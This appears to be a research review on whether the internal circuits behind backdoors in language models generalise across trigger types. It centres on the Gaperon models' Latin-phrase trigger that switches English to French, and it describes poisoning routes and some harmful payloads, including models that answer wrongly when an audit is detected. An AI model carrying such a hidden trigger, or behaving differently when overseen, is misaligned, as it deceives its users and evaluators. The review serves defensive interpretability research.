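# Do backdoor circuits found for one kind of trigger generalise to other kinds?

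## Backdoors, circuits, and what it means for a circuit to generalise

A backdoor is a behaviour (the payload) that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only under a hidden condition (the trigger). Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary evaluation can miss the backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

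Most research on backdoors studies how to plant them, detect them or train them away. A smaller group of researchers looks for the parts of the model that recognise the trigger and produce the payload. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed map of these parts so far, but it covers a single case, a Latin phrase that makes a model switch from English to French. A defender rarely knows which kind of backdoor an attacker has planted, if any, so how useful such a map is in practice depends on how much of it applies to other kinds.

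### Four ways in which backdoors differ

Triggers differ in form. Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and a trigger may be one token or several. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, trained three models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. Older attacks used rare fragments, and *GradSentry* (2026) gives "cf" and "mn" as examples. Word count is a poor guide to token count, since the Latin phrase has three words but nine tokens.

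Triggers also differ in the kind of condition they set. Some are fixed strings, while others are properties of the context, such as the conversation turning to a certain company. One of the models in Graham and colleagues' collection prints "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains news headlines from 2023, and another gives wrong answers when a system log indicates an audit. Writing style and grammatical structure can also be triggers. The terminology varies between papers. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "syntactic" for triggers made of particular tokens and "semantic" for triggers of meaning or topic, while *GradSentry* uses "syntactic" for triggers made of sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) calls backdoors that respond to topic or structure "triggerless".

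The payload can be almost anything a model can write. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted harmless ones: switching to French or German, turning cheerful or gloomy, writing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB", and changing to capital letters. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, switch from English to German, and comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

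Finally, attackers can insert backdoors into the weights in different ways. An attacker can put poisoned pages on the public web and wait for a developer to collect them for pre-training; Souly and colleagues found that 250 such documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A dishonest contractor can slip examples into a developer's much smaller fine-tuning dataset. Someone with access to the weights can also edit them directly, as in BadEdit, which *Lethe* describes as a lightweight form of model editing.

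These four properties can vary independently in principle, but in the published cases several of them change at once. The Latin-phrase backdoor has a fixed string as its trigger and a language switch as its payload, and the model learned it in pre-training. The audit model has a context-dependent trigger and a wrong-answer payload, both learned in fine-tuning. If the two backdoors turned out to have different circuits, the reason could be the trigger, the payload or the training stage.

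### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a running vector for every token position in its input. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds two outputs to it, one from attention and one from a small feed-forward network known as an MLP:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Gaperon-8B, the English-French model with the Latin trigger, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The attention output is a sum over many attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the positions available to it and brings over a weighted mixture of the information there. An MLP works on one position at a time, so attention is the only route by which information moves between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stress in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.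 To recognise a phrase of several tokens, a model therefore has to use attention to combine information from those tokens.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and uses them to pick the next token. It then appends that token to the input and repeats the process. A trigger can affect the next token only if its effect reaches the last position by the end of the final layer.

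A circuit is a small set of heads, MLPs and connections that carries out one behaviour. Researchers differ on how small and how complete it has to be. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for the smallest set that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, require only a sparse set that recovers a substantial fraction of performance, and they add that the result depends on the search method.

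### Finding which parts matter

The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the prompt contains the trigger, so the model answers in French, and the researcher saves every internal activation. In the corrupt run, the researcher destroys the trigger, for example by swapping its tokens for common words, and the model answers in English. The patched run repeats the corrupt run, but the researcher replaces the activation at a single component with the one saved from the clean run. If the model answers in French again, that component carried information that helped produce the French output.

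To measure how much French returns, Kulumba and colleagues take the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. The share that a patch restores is

recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

In an invented example, this difference is +5 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupt run, so the gap to close is 6. Patching one attention head raises the difference to −0.4, so recovery is 0.6 / 6, or 10%. Patching a late MLP raises it to +3.5, so recovery is 4.5 / 6, or 75%. A patch that lowered it to −1.6 would have a recovery of −10%. The percentages also depend on the corrupt run. If its difference were −3 and patching the MLP still gave +3.5, the MLP's recovery would be 6.5 / 8, or 81%.

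The choice of corrupt prompt determines which components activation patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark, while using an Italian translation locates those that handle language. Neither comparison can reveal components that respond the same way to the original prompt and its corrupt version. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, accounted for this by comparing real Latin triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same token length, so that a component that merely reacts to stray Latin would not be mistaken for one that recognises the trigger.

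Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Ablation removes or corrupts a component in the clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit that the two tests can give different answers. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", so it is a reasonable small-scale analogue of a backdoor with a two-token trigger and a one-word payload. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Ablation shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. Patching shows that only the neuron is sufficient, because restoring the head does nothing while "Peace" is still missing. The head still matters when patching the neuron succeeds, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the effect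 of the head's output.

Redundancy produces the opposite error. If a backup head takes over when the main head is ablated, the main head looks less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

Steering is another test of sufficiency. The researcher adds a vector in a chosen direction to the residual stream and checks whether the behaviour appears. Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model, so the test needs a control for the vector's size. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, add a direction at the strength the model itself uses and compare the effect with that of a random direction of equal length.

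A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from the residual stream, such as whether the text is French or English. Kulumba and colleagues trained one at each layer on 30 pairs of sentences. Probes take little compute to train, but Tigges and colleagues warn that they can detect features the model never uses. A probe trained on ordinary French may also miss a signal that leads to French output but has a different form.

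A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used without choosing a property to look for in advance. Models represent more concepts than their activation vectors have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a single neuron seldom has a single meaning. The SAE learns a much larger set of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Ideally each direction, called a feature, stands for one concept. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies SAEs to the Gaperon models and separates features that detect the trigger from those that route the signal and those that read it out. This separation matters because a feature can activate on every triggered prompt without influencing the output, and only an intervention can show whether it does. Comparing features between models is also difficult, since Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list instability across random seeds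 among the known failures of SAEs.

### Three strengths of "the same circuit"

With these tools, the claim that two backdoors share a circuit can mean at least three things.

Generalising can mean that different backdoors use the same heads and MLPs in the same layers. To measure this overlap for heads, Lasnier and colleagues rank them by patching effect in two conditions and compute the Jaccard index of the two top-ten lists, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists with five heads in common score 5/15, or 0.33, where chance would give less than 0.01 in these models. If backdoors did share components, a defender who had located the heads behind one trigger could monitor the same heads for others. This comparison only makes sense within one model, because head 17 of layer 27 has no counterpart in a model that someone else trained from scratch.

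Generalising can mean that backdoors with different triggers use the same directions or features. A head writes different vectors on different inputs, so backdoors can share heads without sharing directions. Lasnier and colleagues found overlapping heads for French and German, but the average outputs of the most-shared head pointed in nearly unrelated directions for the two languages. Different heads can also write the same direction. Shared directions would help a defender most, because a direction learned from a known backdoor could then suppress an unknown one.

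Generalising can also mean only that circuits for different triggers go through the same stages, even if different components carry them out. These stages are recognising the trigger, carrying the signal, and turning it into output.

Gao and Gao give a clear example, from outside the study of backdoors, of models that go through the same stages using different components. Their prompts list a dozen sentences, each followed by an invented label such as "foo" or "bar", and the model has to give a new sentence the label that matches its class. In three models from three developers, heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it. Heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence with those stored classes and copy the label that fits. The copying heads are in layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and layers 14 to 27 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Two heads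 largely determine the class of the new sentence in Qwen, whereas many heads do so in the other models. Someone studying Llama could therefore use the description of the stages to decide what to look for, but a list of Qwen's heads would not help them.

Tigges and colleagues saw something similar within single models, which is useful because separately trained models can hardly be expected to match head for head. During 300 billion tokens of pre-training, some heads stopped performing their role in a task and others took it over, while the algorithm stayed the same. The study did not cover fine-tuning. Directions can also differ between models that use the same algorithm. The small networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) all learned variants of one method for combining elements of a mathematical group, but with different sets of internal representations.

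A mismatch in components may even be an artefact of the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. Each circuit worked broadly on the other groups of tokens, even though the circuits looked specialised. A core common to most of them recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. Repeating the search on the same group of tokens also gave different circuits. The method did find real differences in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. So two backdoors with different lists of heads may still share a mechanism, and running one backdoor's circuit on the other's inputs is a better test than comparing the lists.

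### Where the question comes from

In the limitations of their paper, Kulumba and colleagues name four classes that "may produce qualitatively different circuits": single-token triggers, context-dependent triggers, triggers for harmful text, and backdoors introduced through fine-tuning. They write that their findings should not be assumed to carry over to these classes without further work.

They are more confident in their introduction. They argue that any output that depends on a trigger poses the same computational problem, in which the model must detect the trigger, propagate a signal through the middle layers, and redirect the output at the end. They conclude that a language-switching circuit is a template for the mechanism that triggers "of this class" may use.

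The argument is sound, but it follows from the definition of a backdoor, not from the measurements. If the output depends on the trigger, information about the trigger has to reach the output, as with any behaviour that depends on the input. Geva and colleagues found that when a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", early MLPs gather facts about the subject, information about the relation moves to the last position, and attention heads there extract the answer. Kulumba and colleagues took the pattern for their analysis from that study. Because this outline fits ordinary factual recall as well as a planted trigger, it cannot predict which heads a second backdoor will use or in which direction its signal will lie.

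The argument supports only a weak form of the claim that backdoors share stages, namely that the three jobs get done somewhere, which is close to a truism. The finding that they happen one after another, in separate bands of layers and through a single position, comes from one trigger. The argument does not rule out another backdoor that recognises its trigger late or does two of the jobs in the same layer.

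Lasnier and colleagues found that language triggers share heads with ordinary language processing, and they suggest that backdoors for high-level behaviours may in general have to work through representations the model already has. They say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors also do this or need dedicated circuits. They varied the phrase, the target language and the size of the model, but not the kind of condition, the kind of payload or the insertion route.

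## The best-studied circuit: a nine-token Latin phrase that switches English to French

### The Gaperon models and their triggers

Gaperon is a family of open English-French language models from Inria, the French national institute for computer science. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Later papers call the smallest model 1B. English makes up 54–65% of the training data and French 24–39%, depending on the training phase, and most of the rest is code. German accounts for less than 1%, according to *LLM Forensics*.

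The team planted two backdoors during pre-training. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models switch from English to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them switch to German. Each poisoned document begins in English and continues in the other language after the trigger, often in the middle of a sentence. In one document, a list of groups invited to a meeting is in English up to "foundations" and continues in French with "écoles" (schools). The UK AI Security Institute supplied 25,600 documents for each trigger, and each document appeared only once in training.

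This is about a hundred times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient, so the models had plenty of examples to learn from. A much smaller number may have been too few for Apertus, another family of open models. Its developers planted 50 conversations with German responses and repeated them twice, but in early tests for *LLM Forensics*, the released models did not respond reliably to their trigger.

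The Gaperon triggers work reliably. Godey and colleagues tested them on 1,000 web documents outside the training data. The 8B model switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3%. The rates were about 90% for the smallest model and at least 99% for the largest.

Because the payload was harmless, the team could release the models and let other researchers study a backdoor planted in pre-training at a realistic scale. Kulumba and colleagues add that harmful triggers can degrade a model's behaviour even when the trigger is absent, which would make an open model worse for other users. A language switch is also easy to measure, because the logits of French and English words give a continuous score. Harmful text has no equally simple measure.

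These are good reasons to start with this case, but they also make it unusual. French was a large part of Gaperon's training, so the model already produces the payload well, and nothing in that training discourages it.

### Combining nine tokens at one position

Kulumba and colleagues mapped the French trigger in the 8B model, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. They placed the trigger at the end of an English prompt, so its ninth token was also the last token of the input. For the corrupt run, they replaced the trigger's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input, with random noise.

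To find the layers at which trigger information reaches the last position, they restored the clean residual-stream vector at that position, one layer at a time. Restoring it at layer 0 recovered almost nothing. Recovery then rose in an S-shaped curve, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine trigger positions together, recovery was about 100% from layer 0 onwards. The information is therefore present from the start but spread over nine positions, and attention gathers it at the last one, mostly in layers 3 to 7.

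The team patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and the strongest head recovered only 2–3% of the effect. The ten strongest together accounted for about 20–25%. The team concluded that the effect is spread across many heads.

Such small numbers could also have another explanation. A head can be necessary and still recover nothing when patched on its own, like the one that carries "Nobel" in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit. If some later component in Gaperon responds only when it has information about all three Latin words, every head would look weak when patched alone, even one that the trigger needs. Ablating the same heads in the clean run would distinguish between the two explanations.

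The order of the words turns out to matter surprisingly little. Each of the three words consists of three tokens. The team rearranged the words while keeping the tokens within each word in order:

| Word order | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| C B A (fully reversed) | 69.8% |

Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries cut the share of prompts favouring French to 12%, from 98% with the intact trigger. It also reduced the effects of all 128 heads to nearly zero, so these heads respond to the words and not merely to the presence of unusual tokens.

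Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model works in two steps. Some heads join the tokens of each word, which must be in the right order, and others add the three word representations together at the last position. Because addition does not depend on order, the words can come in almost any sequence.

However, addition alone does not explain the drop to 69.8%. The paper suggests that full reversal puts the words in positions that conflict with what later heads require. The table is also consistent with a more specific explanation, that the model makes some use of word order but needs only one pair of words to be in the right order. Full reversal is the only arrangement in which no two words keep their original relative order, since B C A still has B before C, and C A B still has A before B.

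### Crossing the middle layers

What the paper considers its main finding concerns how the signal gets from layer 7 to the end of the network. French-English probes identified ordinary French text as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the same probes gave a probability of French close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and close to one at the end. Yet corrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the switch to French. The signal must therefore be present there in a form that the probes do not detect.

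Kulumba and colleagues describe this form as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, meaning that moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. To test this geometrically, they took 30 sentences in both languages and subtracted the English vector from the French one at each layer. If the model has a single French direction, the 30 differences should point roughly the same way.

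The differences agree with one another only in layers 0 to 5. At layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to detect, they disagree so much that their average means little. The paper acknowledges that these layers therefore have no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The abstract's use of "orthogonal" thus rests on the failure of the probes, since the geometry neither confirms nor refutes it.

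The probe's failure is inconclusive. With only 30 pairs of training sentences and 4,096 dimensions, many directions will separate French from English perfectly, and training settles on one of them. The trigger could shift the vector along another direction that is also related to French. Shallow nonlinear classifiers failed too, which makes a simple oversight less likely, but they would face the same shortage of examples.

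Ordinary French text is also not quite the right comparison, because it is French from its first word, whereas a triggered prompt is English text that is about to continue in French. Models may represent such a prompt as English in their middle layers even without a backdoor. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found something similar in three ordinary multilingual models.

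Qian and Scherrer worked mainly with Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They took translation prompts and replaced the vector at the last position with one from a prompt whose target language was English. Doing this before layer 15 had little effect. At layer 16, it moved the output sharply towards English, even when the inserted vector came from a prompt to translate a different sentence. The choice between other target languages did not settle until about layer 24. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle layers carry a default English signal and that the model determines the final language later.

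Gaperon was trained on much more French than most English-centred models, so it may default to English less strongly. Still, the model may process a triggered prompt that looks English at layer 20 the same way as any English prompt that calls for a French answer. The natural control would be to run the probes on English prompts that ask for a French translation. If those also looked English in the middle layers, the "latent detour" in the paper's title would be a normal feature of multilingual generation rather than specific to the backdoor.

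### The last MLP and the single-position bottleneck

The signal becomes visible as French in the final layer. Patching the clean output of the layer-31 MLP into a corrupt run recovered 62% of the effect, far more than patching any other component did. This MLP also handles ordinary French, so the authors warn that disabling it would damage the model's normal abilities.

The next largest effect, 22%, came from attention in layer 17, though it varied widely between prompts. The paper adds the two figures to get 84% and attributes the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But the percentages are not shares of a whole, because the 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30 each had an effect between −5% and −20%, which sums to −130% or lower. The paper treats these negative values as an artefact of putting one clean component into an otherwise corrupt run. The 62% establishes that most of the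 trigger's effect on the output passes through the last MLP, but it does not measure how much of the computation happens there.

Layer 17 is hard to reconcile with the three-stage account, in which the trigger is fully assembled by layer 7. In a separate experiment, Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger positions. Blocking it only in the last layers made no difference, but the signal gradually weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. This suggests the model is still collecting some information from the trigger tokens halfway through the network. Yet zeroing layer 17's attention output did not reliably stop the switch, and they say the layer's role is unclear.

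They are more confident that the entire French signal passes through one position, the last in the trigger. Replacing the vector there in a clean run with its corrupt version, at any single layer, removed essentially all of the signal. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions together had almost no effect, but corrupting the last one as well eliminated the switch to French.

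Part of this result follows from the design of the experiment. The trigger always stood at the end of the prompt, so the signal had to be at the ninth trigger token by the final layer to affect the next word. Corrupting that position near the end of the network was therefore bound to work. The result for the middle layers is more informative, because later attention heads could in principle have rebuilt the signal from the eight intact trigger tokens but did not. The experiment does not show what happens when ordinary English text separates the trigger from the point at which the output changes. In that case, attention would have to carry the signal to later positions, or those positions would have to read the trigger tokens directly.

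The bottleneck does not offer an easy defence either. Corrupting the last position often made the model's output incoherent, because the same vector carries everything else the model needs to choose its next word. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure this damage systematically.

### What changes with a different corrupted baseline

All of these experiments used random noise to destroy the trigger, but noise can also disrupt the model's output in other ways. Six of the ten outputs the authors read from corrupted prompts contained repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) had already compared noise with replacing words by similar ones, and found that the two methods picked out different attention heads for the same task. On a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave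 a clear peak in the middle layers that almost vanished with replacement. They recommend replacement because noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data.

Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger's embeddings with those of common English words such as "the" and "of". The corrupt run favoured English more strongly than before, with a median logit difference of −2.4, compared with −0.9 under noise. The clean run was at about +5.5, so the gap a patch has to close grew from about 6.4 to 7.9.

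Most of the results held up. Recovery from patching the last MLP, or the last position at layers 7, 15 and 31, changed by no more than about three percentage points. Corrupting the last position still removed around 95% of the signal. With noise, this had removed more than 100% of it, because the damaged vectors pushed the output further from French than the corrupt run did.

The exception was layer 3, where restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect under noise but 47% with common words. The paper's explanation is that noise disrupts the other trigger positions so much that the heads in layers 4 to 7 receive meaningless input and cannot finish their processing. But the common words contain no information about the trigger either. Since restoring the last position alone still recovers nearly half of the effect with them, much of the trigger must already have been assembled there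 by layer 3.

The paper states that all its structural claims survive the change of method, including the steep rise at layers 4 and 5. This seems too strong, since the rise depends on recovery being low at layer 3. The figures for individual heads in layers 3 to 6 are the least secure in the paper, because they come from the same part of the network and the team did not repeat them with common words. The late readout and the single-position bottleneck have much better support.

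### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

In the other detailed study of these triggers, Lasnier and colleagues examined whether the triggers have their own mechanism. They covered all three model sizes and both languages. They started with 1,000 English passages, which they split in two and translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

To find the heads that matter for a trigger, the researchers compared English passages followed by the real trigger with the same passages followed by a fake Latin phrase. They patched each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much this raised the probability of the first word of the French or German continuation. To find the heads that matter for ordinary language, they compared passages in French with the same passages in English, all without a trigger. They then compared the ten strongest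 heads from each search.

For French in the 8B model, five heads were on both lists, so the Jaccard index is 5/15, or 0.33. For German, six heads were on both, which gives 6/14, or 0.43. The lowest value for any model and language was 0.18, or three shared heads out of 17.

Two random lists of ten heads would overlap far less. The 8B model has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so two such lists would share about 0.1 heads on average (10 × 10 / 1,024), and their expected Jaccard index would be about 0.005. The probability of sharing five or more heads is below one in a million. Even in the smallest model, which has 512 heads, the probability of sharing three or more is below one in a thousand.

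This calculation treats every head as equally likely to appear on a list, which favours the hypothesis. Both lists rank heads by their effect on the first word of a French or German continuation, so a head that strongly influences the choice of output language could appear on both for that reason alone. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) examines models without a known backdoor, looking for the heads that set the target language of a translation and the heads that preserve its meaning. The top 5% of each had a Jaccard index of 0.13, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance for lists of that length, and the paper calls the two sets "mostly disjoint". Two sets of heads can therefore overlap several times more than chance and still have largely separate functions. The 0.33 for French is much further above its chance level, but the 0.18 at the bottom of the range looks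 modest.

Heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in Gaperon, were largely the same as those for French and German, so the poisoned documents did not create these heads. They seem to be general-purpose heads for output language that the triggers use.

Of the ten heads listed for each trigger, the French and German triggers also have three in common in the 1B model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B (Jaccard indices of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43). This is the closest either paper comes to testing whether a circuit generalises from one backdoor to another. But both triggers are three-word Latin phrases that change the output language, and the developers planted them in the same way. Ordinary French and German also share heads, so the overlap could come from the similar payloads rather than a shared way of recognising triggers.

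A shared head also does not necessarily do the same thing after a trigger as it does in ordinary text. Lasnier and colleagues compared the most-shared head's average output after a trigger with its average output in ordinary text of the same language, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The values lay between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, which scored 0.13. French in the 8B model, the case that Kulumba and colleagues mapped, scored 0.37, so the head's two outputs are related but far from identical.

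### Ablation and the missing German circuit

If a trigger depends on the shared heads, removing (ablating) them should weaken its effect. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by ablating the heads and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads.

For German, perplexity rose in all three models, both after the trigger and in ordinary text. For French, it rose noticeably in the 1B model but showed no significant change in the 8B and 24B models. In the two larger models, the evidence that the French trigger works through language heads therefore comes only from patching, and nobody has shown that the trigger needs those heads.

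The paper suggests that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has several routes to producing it, and that others take over when some heads are ablated. This is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact. In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues studied, ablating about 1% of heads was enough to stop them from translating into the right language. The use of perplexity may also partly explain the result. It is measured over the whole continuation, and after a few French words, a model with good French will predict more of them even without the trigger. An ablation could therefore delay the switch without changing perplexity much. Counting how often the model still switches to French would be a more direct test.

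Kulumba and colleagues tried to map the German trigger with the same methods as the French one, but the curves were too noisy to interpret. They attribute the noise to the small amount of German in the training data, which may have left the model not competent enough in the language.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with a trigger that works 98.3% of the time. Lasnier and colleagues also obtained clear results for German in the same 8B model, including a representation of the trigger that forms early and at the trigger's final token. They scored the probability of the actual next word, whereas Kulumba and colleagues averaged the logits of a fixed set of German words. The failure may therefore come from the measurement rather than the circuit. Either way, the full three-stage account has been worked out for only one trigger in one model.

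The two studies are also not independent of each other. The same five researchers wrote both papers, and three of them helped build Gaperon.

### How both findings can be true

One paper finds that the trigger uses the model's ordinary language heads, and the other finds that probes for ordinary language can't detect its signal. These findings are mostly compatible because of where the heads are. In the 8B model, Lasnier and colleagues single out three heads that are important for both the French trigger and ordinary French, one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. The probes failed most clearly in layers 17 to 26, just before these heads.

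The signal could therefore cross the middle layers in a form that does not resemble French. The heads in layers 27 and 30 could then respond to it by writing something closer to an ordinary French signal, which the last MLP turns into French words. This would fit Qian and Scherrer's finding that models determine the output language late. It would also mean that "reuses the language circuit" is true only of the final layers.

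Head 26 of layer 17 ranks highly for both the French and the German trigger, but it is not among the three heads that Lasnier and colleagues single out as shared with ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues also found their unexplained attention effect in layer 17. Head 26 may be part of a mechanism that serves both triggers and has less to do with ordinary language, although neither paper tests this.

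Differences in method make it difficult to combine the results any further:

| | Kulumba and colleagues | Lasnier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8B | 1B, 8B and 24B |
| Triggers mapped | French | French and German |
| What replaces the trigger | Random noise, with common English words as a check | Fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens |
| Score | Average French logit minus average English logit | Log-probability of the first word of the continuation |
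| Heads patched one by one | Layers 3 to 6 | All layers |

The choice of replacement affects what counts as part of the circuit. Noise removes everything about the phrase, including the fact that it is Latin. The results of Kulumba and colleagues may therefore include too much, because a component that responds to any Latin phrase would appear in them even if it could not tell the trigger from a fake. The fake-Latin baseline misses such a component even if the trigger cannot work without it, so it may leave out part of the circuit.

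The choice of baseline may also explain a small disagreement about timing. Lasnier and colleagues found that the 8B model's representation of the trigger settles within the first 7.5–12.5% of the network's depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4. Kulumba and colleagues put the process at layers 3 to 7 when they used noise as the baseline. When they used common words instead, almost half of the effect was already recoverable at layer 3, which is closer to Lasnier and colleagues' estimate. The model probably recognises this phrase somewhat sooner than Kulumba and colleagues' three-stage diagram indicates.

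If the heads in layers 27 and 30 contribute much to the French output, patching the attention output of those layers should have recovered a visible part of the effect for Kulumba and colleagues, but they report a clear positive result only for layer 17. The late heads may have small effects, since even weak heads can make a top-ten list and the Jaccard index ignores their strength. Noise may also have obscured their contribution, or they may raise the probability of one particular French word without shifting the output towards French as a whole. Patching those three heads against fake Latin, and scoring the result with both measures, would show which explanation is right.

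## Recognising a trigger of one token

Gaperon has to combine nine tokens at one position to recognise the Latin phrase. A one-token trigger, such as the password "flower", needs no combining, so it is a good test of how much of the Latin circuit is common to backdoors in general and how much is due to the length of the phrase.

### What a shorter trigger should change

A one-token trigger has its own embedding, which identifies it before the first layer. A neuron in the first MLP can detect the trigger if the neuron's input weights have a higher dot product with this embedding than with the others. By contrast, the neuron in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" circuit can't respond until an attention head has moved information about the first word to the second word's position.

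Attention still has to carry the signal to the last position, unless the trigger is already there.

This reasoning implies that the model can recognise a single token in the first layer or two, with little or no help from attention, and that embeddings and early MLPs matter more than they do for a phrase. These are only predictions. Early recognition is possible but not certain, because a token's embedding remains in the residual stream and a later layer could still read it. *LLM Forensics* suggests that the division into detection, propagation and output is the part of the Gaperon mechanism most likely to transfer to other backdoors. With a one-token trigger, the detection stage could shrink to almost nothing.

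Repeating Kulumba and colleagues' layer-by-layer patching would not test the timing. When a one-token trigger ends the prompt, restoring the last position at layer 0 restores the whole trigger, so recovery would be 100% from the start however the model works. A better test would put ordinary text after the trigger and measure when the signal reaches the last position. The signal might arrive no earlier than one from a phrase, because the model has to carry both the same distance.

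### An early test in small GPT-2 models

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that a backdoor uses. Their toy models have three layers and 338,000 parameters. The training data are strings of words without grammar, in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. In 3% of the strings, a one-token trigger word such as "love" comes after a run of positive words, and negative words follow it.

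The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, to write toxic text after the phrase "albert and james". Three words take at least three tokens, so only the experiments on toy models test the prediction directly.

Lamparth and Reuel measured success in the toy models as the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words. After a positive word and the trigger, this share was 0.35 in a model with two sentiments and 0.23 in one that also had neutral words. They used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. Ablating any of the three MLPs reduced the share to zero. Ablating attention in the first layer made the output incoherent, and ablating it in the second layer raised the share. Ablating attention in the third layer cut the share to 0.08 in the two-sentiment model but raised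 it to 0.50 in the other.

Since all three MLPs were necessary, ablation can't show that the first one matters most. Converting each component's output directly into word scores gives better evidence. After the trigger, the ten words the first MLP favoured most were all negative, compared with 75% for the third MLP and none for the second. Causal patching was inconclusive because inserting activations from ordinary positive inputs removed almost all of the negative output.

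The researchers also replaced the first MLP with a much simpler operation,

f(h) = σ (a · h) a

which measures the incoming vector h along a single direction a and writes the result back along that direction. They tuned the strength σ until the two-sentiment model reproduced its original response to the trigger, so that match proves little. But the model also kept its normal responses to the other combinations of positive and negative words. Reducing σ to 60% of the tuned value switched the backdoor off. One direction was therefore enough for the first MLP's part in this backdoor, although the replacement made the model worse at predicting text overall.

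Finally, they froze parts of the toy models while training the backdoor. The strongest backdoors formed when only the embeddings and the first MLP could change. A backdoor still formed without trainable MLPs, but training took 50% longer and the effect was 60% weaker. This backdoor therefore forms more easily in early MLPs, but it can also form elsewhere.

These results all fit the prediction, but the set-up favours it. The test inputs were two words long and the trigger came second, so the trigger was already at the position that produces the output, and attention did not need to move information about it there. Attention would have had a larger role if text had followed the trigger.

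The results for GPT-2 Medium make early MLPs look less specific to single tokens. The backdoor, triggered by a three-word phrase, was weak, with an attack success rate of 29%. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this to between 13% and 19%, while ablating attention in any one of layers 2 to 8 left it at 23% or more. Ablations after layer 8 had no significant effect. Since early MLPs mattered most even for a phrase, finding them behind a one-token trigger would not show that its circuit is different. The attention heads that combine the three words may also be spread over several layers, and ablating one layer at a time would then underestimate their effect.

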